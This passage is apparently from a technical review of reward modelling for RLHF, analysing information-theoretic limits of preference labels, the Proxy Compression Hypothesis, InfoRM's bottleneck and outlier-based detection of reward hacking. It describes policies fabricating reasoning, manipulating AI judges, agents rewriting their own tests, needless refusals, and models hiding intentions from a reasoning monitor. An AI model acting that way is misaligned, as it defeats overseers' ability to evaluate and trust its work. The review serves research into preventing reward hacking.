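for any number of labels. If the shared judgment contains 2 bits about the target, the risk stays at or above 0.7 even with a million labels. For example, annotators who cannot spot a subtle flaw in a proof will approve of it in the first comparison and in the thousandth. More labels of this kind only teach the reward model the shared mistake more precisely. Better-qualified annotators, more time or different questions might help.

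The value of more labels depends on how independent annotators' errors are. We can't infer this from the capacity of a single label. High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their errors are independent either, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree.

### The same capacity in an upper bound

Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a learner's loss on new data. The limit is the loss on the training data plus a penalty for how far training has moved the learner. Let Q be a distribution over the learner's parameters fixed before training, and P the distribution after training on m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

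risk ≤ training loss + √[(KL(P ‖ Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The capacity enters through the divergence. Cao shows that the average of KL(P ‖ Q) over datasets is at most

mC + m · I(U; context) + ρ + KL(p ‖ Q)

where C is now in nats, ρ limits what the parameters retain about the labels beyond the targets themselves, and p is the average of P over datasets. The idea is that a learner cannot absorb more about people's values than the feedback contains.

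The first term grows as fast as its divisor, 2m, so it adds √(C/2) to the bound however many labels there are. With a capacity of 2 bits (1.386 nats), this is 0.83. Greater capacity therefore improves the lower bound but worsens the upper one.

In the example, the upper bound is uninformative because it is at least 1.53, and the risk can never exceed 1. The bound applies to the true risk only if the training loss measures the expected true loss given each label, which requires knowing how labels relate to targets. This training loss averages at least 0.7, because no action can do better after one label, and the bound's other term brings the total to at least 1.53. A PAC-Bayes bound computed from the measured divergence instead of the capacity may still be informative, because the actual divergence may be much smaller than the capacity allows.

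Cao also offers an explanation of reward hacking. The parameters hold information about the targets and about the annotators' noise and biases. Capacity limits the information about the targets, so optimisation that continues past this limit has to fit the noise and biases. This is a reasonable account of how a learner picks up annotators' quirks, but it is not a theorem about reward hacking, because the model contains no policy trained against a reward model and no proxy that rises while the true reward falls. The limit also grows in proportion to the number of labels, m.

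### Choosing rules that reveal the true preference

If each label can carry only a little information, it matters what annotators assess. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) have a language model score both responses in a comparison under each of 100 safety rules, such as respecting privacy or condemning violence. They keep the five rules on which the scores differ most, with some weight on relevance to the prompt, and label the response with the higher average score as preferred. They then train a smaller model to choose the five rules directly.

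Their theorem states that selecting the largest score differences maximises the mutual information between the rules' separate labels and a hidden true preference. Much of this result follows from the proof's assumption that a rule's label is more informative about the true preference when the score difference d is larger in magnitude, with a reliability of σ(|d|). The proof also assumes that the rules' errors are independent given the true preference, which is doubtful when one language model does all the scoring.

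The proof makes a repairable mistake by adding up the information from each rule, because with independent errors the sum is only an upper limit on the total. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a rule is at most 73% reliable and carries at most 0.16 bits. Seven rules at that maximum would add up to 1.12 bits about a preference that contains only 1 bit. The conclusion still holds because random flips can turn a more reliable label into a less reliable one. By the data processing inequality, replacing a weak rule with a stronger one therefore cannot reduce the total information. Averaging the five scores can still lose some of that information.

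In the experiments, 1,000 comparisons labelled with this method raised an existing reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 95.1%. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and five random rules gave 93.3%. The gain came from requests that a chatbot should refuse. On harmless requests containing alarming words, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%, so the new labels also made the model score refusals somewhat too highly. Li, Gao and colleagues could not measure information about the true preference because it is hidden.

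### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues start from known cases of reward hacking and look for a common cause. In their account, the true reward depends on many features of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator, which may be a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic test, applies a "compression operator" to these features and returns a simple score. Different responses can then receive the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated argument both satisfy a flawed checker. The Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three forces:

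- **Objective compression** creates blind spots, where the score stays high although the true reward is low.
- **Optimisation amplification** pushes the policy into the blind spots.
- **Co-adaptation** of policy and evaluator often stabilises the blind spots instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues formalise little of the hypothesis. They write the true reward as a function of the features, the evaluator as a compressed function of them, and the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy. They give no measure of how much information the compression loses, no condition under which optimisation must lower the true reward, and no equation for co-adaptation. Their claim that hacking is inevitable is therefore not a theorem. The proxy gap is also not well defined for a reward model trained on comparisons, because adding a constant to every score changes only the gap.

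As Wahi noted, compression need not lead to hacking. The true reward in this notation is also a single number, so it must also give many different responses the same score. Harm occurs only when responses of different quality get the same score, or when a worse response scores higher than a better one.

Even a harmful tie does not directly push the optimiser to replace a valid proof with a fabricated one. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy produces the two in the same proportion as the reference policy did. The true reward can still fall if training favours the tied responses as a group and most of them are bad. Wang and colleagues add that policies drift towards fabrication because it is easier. This is plausible, since convincing arguments are often easier to produce than valid ones, but their notation has no term for difficulty.

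Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of reasoning has far more dimensions than a scalar reward, so arguments with quite different errors can receive the same score. They worry that the score does not show the model where it went wrong, so *STRIDE*, their method for training models to reason, replaces it with written criticism of each step. This problem is separate from reward hacking, because even a score that ranked every answer correctly could have it.

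The hypothesis is more useful as a way of organising cases. Wang and colleagues sort them by what the policy exploits:

| Level | Example | How compression is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Padding, flattery | The score overvalues something easy to measure |
| Representation | Fabricated reasoning with a correct final answer | The score cannot separate valid from invalid reasoning |
| Evaluator | Text that manipulates an AI judge | The policy targets the judge's blind spots |
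| Environment | An agent that rewrites its own tests | The evaluator sees altered evidence |

Fabricated reasoning fits the compression hypothesis best, because a checker with access only to the final answer cannot detect how the model reached it. Padding fits less well, because a reward model with a length bias scores the padded answer higher than the short one instead of giving both the same score. Rewriting tests hardly fits, since even a perfect scoring rule gives wrong results on falsified evidence. "Compression" covers all four levels only if it means almost any flaw in an evaluator, and then it is hard to say what observation would refute the hypothesis.

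Wang and colleagues collect mixed evidence on co-adaptation. Baker and co-authors found that a monitor that read models' written reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks, but when training used the monitor's verdicts, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. Wolf and co-authors, however, found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback can slow overoptimisation, although the benefit shrinks with each round. Updating the evaluator can evidently preserve some blind spots and remove others, and the hypothesis does not predict which will happen.

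### Compressing the response and compressing the objective

The claim that compression prevents reward hacking and the claim that it causes reward hacking are about different variables:

| | Compressing the response | Compressing the objective |
|---|---|---|
| What gets compressed | The text of the responses, X | What people value, U |
| Into what | The representation, S | Labels and scores |
| Who or what causes it | Developers, through the weight β | Annotators' limits, the label format, the evaluator's design |
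| Claimed effect on hacking | Less (Miao and colleagues) | More (Wang and colleagues) |

A reward model can compress its input without compressing the objective, and vice versa. In the eight comparisons from the first section, a representation that kept only detail lost 0.811 bits about the input but nothing about the annotator's preference. A reward model can also retain every word of a response and still have learned from labels that carry no information about its accuracy. Both claims could therefore be true. Wang and colleagues evidently see no conflict, because they list the information bottleneck of Miao and colleagues among the ways to reduce objective compression. They reason that an evaluator that ignores irrelevant features should follow the intended objective more closely.

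That reasoning works only if the labels record what matters, because the bottleneck defines relevance through Y, not U. Suppose people care a great deal about accuracy, but annotators can rarely check it, so the more accurate of two answers wins only 60% of comparisons. Which answer is more accurate then carries 0.029 bits about the label and takes 1 bit to store. If nothing else in the representation makes accuracy more informative about the label, a bottleneck with β at one half will discard it, and compressing the response will make the compression of the objective worse. An ordinary reward model would also learn little about accuracy from these labels, but its representation would be more likely to retain the information, which the model could later learn to use from better labels.

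## Training a reward model through an information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues used the information bottleneck to build a reward model, InfoRM. It replaces the last layer of an ordinary reward model with a noisy vector, 128 numbers long in the best version, and penalises the information in that vector. In most of their experiments, policies trained with InfoRM gave better answers and showed less reward hacking than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. They attribute this to the penalty, which they say filters out content irrelevant to human preference, but the mathematics only partly supports that explanation.

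### From the objective to a loss

InfoRM starts from the objective

I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y)

Miao and colleagues treat the second term, the information about the input that does not concern the label, as a measure of irrelevance to human preference. Neither term is computable for a large network, so they replace both with bounds. The bound on the second term is finite only if S is noisy. The model therefore scores a response in three steps:

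1. A language model reads the prompt and the response. A linear layer turns its final internal vector into 256 numbers, which are the means and standard deviations of 128 independent normal distributions.
2. The model draws one number from each distribution. Together these numbers are S.
3. A small network g turns S into a score.

The random draw in step 2 is an obstacle to training, because gradient descent needs to know how a small change in a mean or a standard deviation would affect the loss. The standard solution, called the reparameterisation trick, writes each entry of S as

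s = m + d · ε

where m is the mean, d is the standard deviation and ε comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With m = 1, d = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, the entry is 0.7. All the randomness is now in ε, so s is an ordinary function of m and d, and raising m by 0.1 raises s by 0.1.

Training minimises

loss = −log σ(g(S_chosen) − g(S_rejected)) + β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

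The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed from noisy vectors. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(S;Y). Each KL term measures how far one response's distribution of S lies from a fixed reference, a standard normal distribution in every entry. Averaged over the data, the sum of the two is an upper bound on I(X;S). For a single entry, the divergence is

KL = ½ · (m² + d² − 1 − ln d²)

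If m = 1 and d = 0.5, this is ½ · (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats. The shifted mean accounts for 0.5 of this and the reduced noise for 0.32. An entry with m = 0 and d = 1 contributes 0 nats. If it has those values for every response, it also carries no information.

The penalty is an upper bound, so it can exceed the true information. For example, an entry with m = 1 and d = 0.5 for every response would carry no information but still add 0.82 nats to the penalty each time. Training can remove this excess by moving the entry back to the reference distribution.

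Suppose each response in a pair has one entry with a divergence of 0.82 nats, the other 127 entries match the reference, and the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.313 + 0.1 · 1.64 = 0.48 nats. If all 128 entries in both responses had that divergence, the penalty alone would be 21 nats. A model that gave every response the same score would have a much lower loss, 0.693 nats with no penalty.

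That trivial model limits how much information InfoRM can retain. At the minimum of the loss, β times the average divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats, because otherwise the trivial model would have a lower loss. With β = 0.1, the divergence summed over the two responses can average at most 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. If random errors flip a quarter of the labels and the model does not memorise them, the Bradley–Terry part of the loss averages at least 0.562 nats. The limit then falls to 1.9 bits per comparison, so most of the 128 entries must be almost pure noise.

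### Whether the penalty targets irrelevant content

The conditional term I(X;S|Y) makes the objective look more selective than the ordinary information bottleneck, which penalises all of I(X;S). The two are in fact equivalent, because I(X;S) is the sum of I(S;Y) and I(X;S|Y), as in the earlier table of four representations. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which splits what S shares with the input and the label together in two ways:

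I(X,Y;S) = I(X;S) + I(Y;S|X)

I(X,Y;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y)

The network computes S from the text without access to the label, so I(Y;S|X) = 0. Therefore

I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y)

Substituting this into InfoRM's objective gives

I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y) = (1 + β) · [I(S;Y) − β/(1 + β) · I(X;S)]

The factor 1 + β does not affect which representation is best, so the conditional objective with weight β favours the same representation as the ordinary one with weight β/(1 + β). Fischer (2020) derives this equivalence in a different notation in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*. For the eight comparisons of detail and length, the conditional objective with β = 1 is 0.189 for keeping both features, 1 for detail only, −0.622 for length only and 0 for an empty representation. These are exactly twice the values of the ordinary objective with β = ½, as expected from the factor 1 + β.

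One small difference is that β/(1 + β) is always below 1, so the conditional objective never penalises a representation that contains only information about the label, however large β is.

Miao and colleagues train InfoRM with the ordinary bottleneck loss rather than the conditional one. In their derivation, they replace I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S), which is never smaller, and then bound I(X;S). A weight of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to 0.111 in the conditional objective, so the replacement hardly matters in practice.

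The bottleneck penalty treats all information about the text alike, so it doesn't specifically target irrelevant content. It penalises a bit about truthfulness as much as a bit about punctuation. InfoRM keeps a feature only if the feature lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by more than the penalty for storing it.

I(X;S|Y) is also a poor measure of irrelevance when labels are noisy. Suppose random errors flip a quarter of the labels, and S records only which response is truly better. S then contains 1 bit about the input but only 0.189 bits about the label. The remaining 0.811 bits count as irrelevant, although they are part of the true preference. Some excess of this kind is unavoidable because, as Fischer points out, I(S;Y) can equal I(X;S) only if the input determines the label. If random errors flip a fraction p of the labels, and either response is equally likely to be better, the ratio of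 I(S;Y) to I(X;S) is at most (1 − 2p)². When p is one quarter, this bound is 0.25, so at least three quarters of the information S retains about the input counts as irrelevant.

The same ratio shows which preferences a given β would remove. Suppose a yes-or-no property matches the label with probability q, and S could record nothing else of use. Each bit that S stores about the property then provides at most (2q − 1)² bits about the label. With β = 0.1, storing it is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.66. A true preference seen through 25% label noise passes this test, with q = 0.75. Accuracy in the earlier example, where the more accurate answer won 60% of comparisons, still fails it, even with β lowered from one half to 0.1. Each stored bit carries a penalty of 0.1 but provides at most 0.04 bits about the label.

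Fischer bounds the conditional term itself by replacing the fixed reference distribution with one that the network learns for each value of the label. The penalty can then fall to zero while S still contains everything the label reveals about the input. He expects this version to approximate the ideal representation more closely, even though the exact objectives are equivalent. In his experiments on image classifiers, models that retained less excess information resisted adversarial examples better, but he treats the link between compression and robustness as a hypothesis.

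### Experiments with a gold reward model

The true reward cannot be observed in ordinary RLHF, so Miao and colleagues first simulated it with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model based on Vicuna, an open chatbot. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, an open dataset. The team used these labels to train proxy reward models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, built on Pythia language models. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each proxy on another 20,000 prompts and scored each policy's responses with both its proxy and the gold model.

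With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is reward hacking by the strict definition. Label noise made this considerably worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout training, with and without noise. Switching to InfoRM improved the final gold score more than enlarging an ordinary reward model did, and enlarging InfoRM improved it further. When the policy trained on prompts from Flan, a different dataset, its gold score stayed fairly stable with InfoRM but dropped sharply with the ordinary proxy.

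A KL penalty is the usual remedy for reward hacking, so the team tested several strengths on the noisy data. Coefficients up to 0.001 reduced hacking and improved the results. Stronger penalties kept the policy so close to the reference that they lowered its final gold score. InfoRM did better than the ordinary proxy did with any of these penalties. The 1.4-billion-parameter experiments also included an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. The team left the ensemble out of the tests of proxy size and of new prompts.

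These simulations are the most direct evidence for InfoRM because they track both the proxy and gold rewards during training. However, the noisy runs flip labels at random, regardless of length, tone or any other feature, so they don't test resistance to the systematic errors that real annotators also make. The gold model's own biases also count as true preferences, so if it overvalues length, a proxy that rewards length is correct by definition. The policy made only one pass over its prompts, and the gold score might still have fallen with more training.

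### Experiments with human preference data

For the more realistic tests, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna-7B as both the starting policy and the base of the reward model. They trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and, in a separate task, on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They then had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies' responses, presenting each pair in both orders. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the policy trained with InfoRM; the rest are ties.

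| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before RL | 57.0–16.0 | 57.1–16.6 | 48.9–20.2 | 73.1–9.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 45.1–23.5 | 70.4–11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 38.5–26.3 | 68.6–9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 37.3–24.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 30.3–29.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

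WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one. InfoRM wins more often than it loses in all twenty comparisons, though its result against WARM on AlpacaFarm is nearly a draw. The team tried three learning rates for the ordinary reward model and WARM, and five strengths for the KL penalty, and reported InfoRM's results against the best settings. The best KL coefficient was again 0.001.

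InfoRM also combines well with the other methods. A WARM model built from InfoRM models beat one built from ordinary reward models by 47.6% to 17.2% on the helpfulness prompts.

InfoRM's margin over each opponent is smallest on AlpacaFarm, the only one of the four test sets with prompts from outside the training data. This slightly weakens the claim that the bottleneck mainly improves generalisation, though accuracy tests fit the claim better. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the ordinary model and InfoRM were almost equal (73.6% and 73.7% for helpfulness, 72.3% and 72.7% for harmlessness). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true answers from common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 40.6%.

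Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses on a dozen sets of prompts. Miao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out information about length. The evidence is indirect, because a policy that stayed closer to the reference policy would also tend to pad its responses less, and the comparison does not control for that distance. A more direct test would be to check how well a small predictor can recover a response's length from S. The team also report fewer needless refusals of harmless requests, but support this with selected examples rather than a count.

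### Four newer models

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reward models were again trained on Anthropic's data, and the prompts for reinforcement learning came in roughly equal numbers from its helpfulness and harmlessness sets. The evaluation added PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts. It compared InfoRM with six alternatives: an ordinary reward model with and without a KL penalty, three kinds of ensemble, and WARM. InfoRM won more often than it lost in 92 of the 96 comparisons across the four models and four test sets.

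The four exceptions are all against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. InfoRM had no such penalty in these comparisons:

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 45.2–19.9 | 39.6–24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 61.5–13.4 | 39.6–32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1–14.7 | **29.7–37.8** | 44.8–19.5 | **31.5–35.5** |
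| Llama3-8B | 63.1–12.1 | **25.1–27.3** | 56.4–10.6 | **24.0–27.1** |

InfoRM's clearest loss is on the harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B. If the test had 1,000 independent prompts, that gap of 8.1 points would be about three standard errors, and the other three gaps would be small enough to be due to chance. InfoRM wins easily on helpfulness prompts with every model, so the type of prompt evidently matters more than the choice of language model. On safety prompts, InfoRM's advantage is small or absent once the ordinary model has a KL penalty, although Miao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent.

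InfoRM still leaves some reward hacking on harmlessness prompts, as its developers acknowledge. During training, they used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses with those of the model it started from. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's win rate fell in the later stages. On helpfulness prompts, it fell with the ordinary reward model but not with InfoRM. To reduce the remaining hacking, they add a further penalty on responses whose representations are unusual.

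The experiments don't directly compare InfoRM with a KL penalty to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, but they compare both to InfoRM with the new penalty. With Llama3-8B on the harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with the new penalty beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 42.1% to 18.8%, but beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by only 32.0% to 26.0%. The bottleneck therefore seems to help Llama3-8B even alongside a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the corresponding results were 35.5% to 20.6% and 34.0% to 21.7%, so the bottleneck made almost no difference. These indirect comparisons are only suggestive, because a judge's preferences need not be transitive.

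One experiment in the 2025 paper used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Its figures for InfoRM are nearly identical to those from 2024, so it is probably the same experiment and not a replication. If so, the mix of prompts might explain why InfoRM beat the KL penalty so clearly on harmlessness prompts in 2024 (44.3% to 11.4%) but not in 2025.

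The accuracy results are similar to the 2024 results. On new comparisons from Anthropic's data, InfoRM differs from the ordinary model by less than half a point, except for a gain of 2.4 points with Llama3-8B on harmlessness. On RewardBench it gains 1.2 to 3.8 points. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and is unaffected by style, it gains only 0.4 to 1.2 points. If the bottleneck thoroughly removed stylistic features, we would expect InfoRM to gain most on RM-Bench.

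### The choice of β and the number of dimensions

In 2024, Miao and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for β, and representations with 32, 64 and 128 entries. The largest value of each, β = 0.1 and 128 entries, gave the best results, so the search did not show where stronger compression or a longer representation would start to make results worse.

The later paper partly fills this gap. With Llama2-7B, β = 0.1 again gave the best win rate. Miao and colleagues report that hacking appeared late in training at smaller values and disappeared at 0.1 and above. They recommend 0.1 rather than a higher value because heavier compression could remove useful information. They measured hacking by counting outliers in InfoRM's own representation, so the test is not independent of the method.

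Besides the penalty, InfoRM differs from an ordinary reward model in having a shorter vector, added noise and an extra network that computes the score. A model with β = 0.001 has all of these features but almost no penalty, so its weaker results suggest that the penalty accounts for some of InfoRM's advantage. The effect of the number of entries in the vector is harder to interpret. With β = 0.1, a response can retain about 5 bits on average, and even 32 entries can hold that much, so a longer vector may simply be easier to train.

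### The judge, the model sizes and independent evidence

All the win rates come from a single version of GPT-4, released in November 2023 and prompted to rank answers as most people would. Miao and colleagues note that the win rates depend on the wording of this prompt. A preference for long answers, a common fault in AI judges, cannot explain InfoRM's success, because InfoRM's policies produce shorter answers than those of the ordinary reward model. A potentially more serious problem is that GPT-4 may miss the same factual mistakes as human annotators, in which case a policy that exploited those mistakes would win comparisons without being better. GPT-4 was also used to label responses as hacked, so its errors affect both the win rates and the evidence about hacking.

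Scale is another open question. The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and Miao and colleagues say that models orders of magnitude larger remain unexplored. A larger reward model might already separate detail from length well enough to gain little from a bottleneck. A stronger policy might also find weaknesses that a 7-billion-parameter policy does not.

The two papers come from largely the same team and share some results, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The code is public, and Li, Cheng and colleagues have used InfoRM as a baseline for their method of removing known biases.

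## Detecting and penalising unusual responses in the compressed representation

Policies trained with InfoRM still show some reward hacking, mainly on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues find that hacked responses tend to lie far from the reference policy's responses in InfoRM's latent space, the space of its representations S. Developers could measure this distance to detect hacking during training, or penalise it to discourage hacking. In their experiments, the measure picks out crude failures such as repetition and needless refusals. There is much weaker support for their claim that the pattern appears only in a compressed representation.

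### Which responses count as hacked

In 2024, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 read each prompt and response and check for three known faults:

- **Redundancy:** the response severely repeats the same content.
- **Excessive caution:** the response refuses a request that raises no real safety issue.
- **Deviation:** much of the response has nothing to do with the question.

They tested the pattern on 16 sets of prompts with a policy based on Vicuna-7B. A year later, Miao and colleagues repeated the test with four language models on 15 sets each. They plotted the representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that keeps neighbouring points together. Hacked responses mostly appeared far from the reference policy's responses, while the trained policy's other responses were mixed in with the reference policy's.

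Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, report that people agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If 5% of responses were hacked, a judge that never reported hacking would also reach 95%. A more serious limitation is that the list omits flattery and confident falsehoods, so a policy that exploited those would look normal. The labels also don't take the reward model's score into account, so they identify bad responses whether or not the fault raised the reward.

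### The Cluster Separation Index

The first measure, from 2024, is the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It takes three steps:

1. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the trained policy's responses into clusters of nearby points in latent space.
2. For each cluster, one finds the centre and its distance d to the nearest response from the reference policy.
3. The CSI is the sum over clusters of the number of responses times d.

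Suppose 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest reference response, and 10 form another whose centre is 6 from the nearest one. The CSI is 90 · 0.2 + 10 · 6 = 78. With ten times as many responses in the same proportions, it would be 780, so CSI values are comparable only between samples of the same size.

When Miao and colleagues trained a policy with an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. With InfoRM, the CSI stayed much lower.

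The CSI can miss isolated outliers. DBSCAN gives every point that belongs to no cluster the same label, and the published pseudocode appears to treat these points as one more cluster. Two outliers on opposite sides of the normal responses would then have a shared centre among those responses, so the CSI would hardly rise.

The 2024 paper also proposes stopping training early when the latest change in the CSI is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. This rule catches sudden jumps, but a steady drift would never trigger it, because each change would equal the average. The paper reports no training run that used the rule. It also acknowledges that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to a set of test prompts.

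### Mahalanobis distance and the outlier probability

The 2025 paper replaces the CSI with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the reference policy's responses vary in each direction:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the representation of one response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference policy's representations. Suppose S has two independent entries with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.01:

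| Response | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25 | 0.000004 |

The second response is closer to the mean but far more unusual, because the second entry of S has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The p-value is the probability that a reference response has a D² at least this large. If the representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as S has entries. In two dimensions, the p-value is exp(−D²/2).

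The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. Miao and colleagues found that the MOP stayed low with InfoRM, but with an ordinary reward model it was low early in training and then rose sharply. When they compared three distances on one model and dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the rest. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for almost every response.

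The p-values depend heavily on how well the normal distribution fits the reference responses. In 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference responses, and the 1% threshold is about 168. If the true variance in every direction were 20% larger than the estimate, about 22% of ordinary responses would exceed that threshold instead of 1%.

Two processing steps make the assumption harder to check. Before estimating the distribution, the team discards reference responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid, which makes the remaining ones look more normal. But the discarded responses also came from the reference policy, and the test would tend to count similar ones as outliers. The team also passes the representations through an extra mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. The low MOP at the start of training suggests that false alarms were rare in these experiments. Computing the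 MOP on fresh responses from the reference policy would test this directly, and the result should be close to 1%.

### A penalty on unusual responses

Information Bottleneck Latent (IBL) regularisation uses the distance as a penalty. The policy maximises

average of r(q, a) − γ · D(s)

where s is InfoRM's representation of response a. The recommended value of γ is 0.1. In the two-dimensional example, the first response then loses 0.15 points and the second 0.5.

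The usual KL penalty depends on the probability of every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. If the policy raises the probability of opening with "Certainly" from 1% to 90%, each response that opens this way adds ln 90 = 4.5 nats to the penalty, even if the change is harmless. IBL penalises the new opening only if it changes the representation. Repetitive text can receive a small KL penalty, because a language model assigns high probability to repeated sentences, but a large penalty under IBL.

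Miao and colleagues call IBL a distribution-level penalty, but it assesses each response separately. A policy whose responses all had the representation μ would receive no penalty, even if it had lost all variety. IBL also penalises ordinary responses. In 128 dimensions, a typical reference response is at a distance of about 11.3 from the mean, which gives a penalty of 1.1 points when γ is 0.1, so the policy can reduce its penalty by moving towards the mean.

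### Whether the penalty is a form of pessimism

Miao and colleagues offer a proof that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of S, r = wᵀs. Training gives an estimate ŵ, and the true weights lie somewhere in an ellipsoid around it:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ B

This ellipsoid is narrow in directions where responses vary a lot, because comparisons there reveal the weights well. It is wide in directions where responses hardly vary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the lowest reward for a response that any weights in the ellipsoid allow:

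ŵᵀs − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance from zero. Measuring it from μ, and writing γ for √B, gives the IBL objective. The intuition is sensible, since a reward model has little basis for scoring responses unlike those it learned from. But the proof needs assumptions that InfoRM does not meet:

- **The score is a weighted sum.** InfoRM computes its score with a small nonlinear network.
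- **The true reward is a weighted sum of the same entries.** This fails if the bottleneck has discarded something people care about, such as accuracy.
- **The training comparisons are independent draws from the reference policy, with an average representation of zero.** In these experiments the comparisons came from Anthropic, which collected them with its own models.

The third assumption also requires the two responses in a comparison to be independent, although both answer the same prompt. Anything in S that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels, so comparisons cannot reveal its weight. Yet Σ may have high variance in that direction, in which case the penalty understates the uncertainty in the weight.

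Even if all the assumptions held, the equivalence would not follow, because the proof swaps the order of an average and a minimum. A pessimistic objective uses one worst set of weights for the whole policy, whereas IBL uses the worst weights for each response separately. Suppose S is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its weight lies between 1 and 3. The average reward is 0 for any weight, so the pessimistic value is 0. IBL takes the worst reward for each response, 1 and −3, which average −1. IBL is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic objective and can be much more cautious.

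### Win rates and early stopping

The table gives win and loss percentages, as judged by GPT-4, for InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone:

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 28.6–27.6 | 41.3–18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 30.7–23.5 | 45.4–24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 34.2–21.0 | 36.4–18.2 |
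| Llama3-8B | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 | 25.7–21.8 | 42.2–17.1 |

IBL wins more often than it loses in each of the sixteen comparisons. Its lead is 15 to 26 points on the two sets of safety prompts, where InfoRM alone still shows some hacking. On the other prompts the lead is usually much smaller, falling to one point for Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm. We would expect this pattern if the penalty mainly prevents hacking.

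InfoRM with IBL beats InfoRM with a KL penalty by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness prompts and 22 to 39 on AlpacaFarm, but by only 4 to 6 on harmlessness prompts and 4 to 12 on PKU-SafeRLHF. IBL is therefore only slightly better than KL on the safety prompts, where hacking is a problem, and its main advantage is that it reduces performance less on the others. This may be because each training run uses a single KL coefficient for all its prompts, so a penalty strong enough for the safety prompts may limit the policy's improvement elsewhere.

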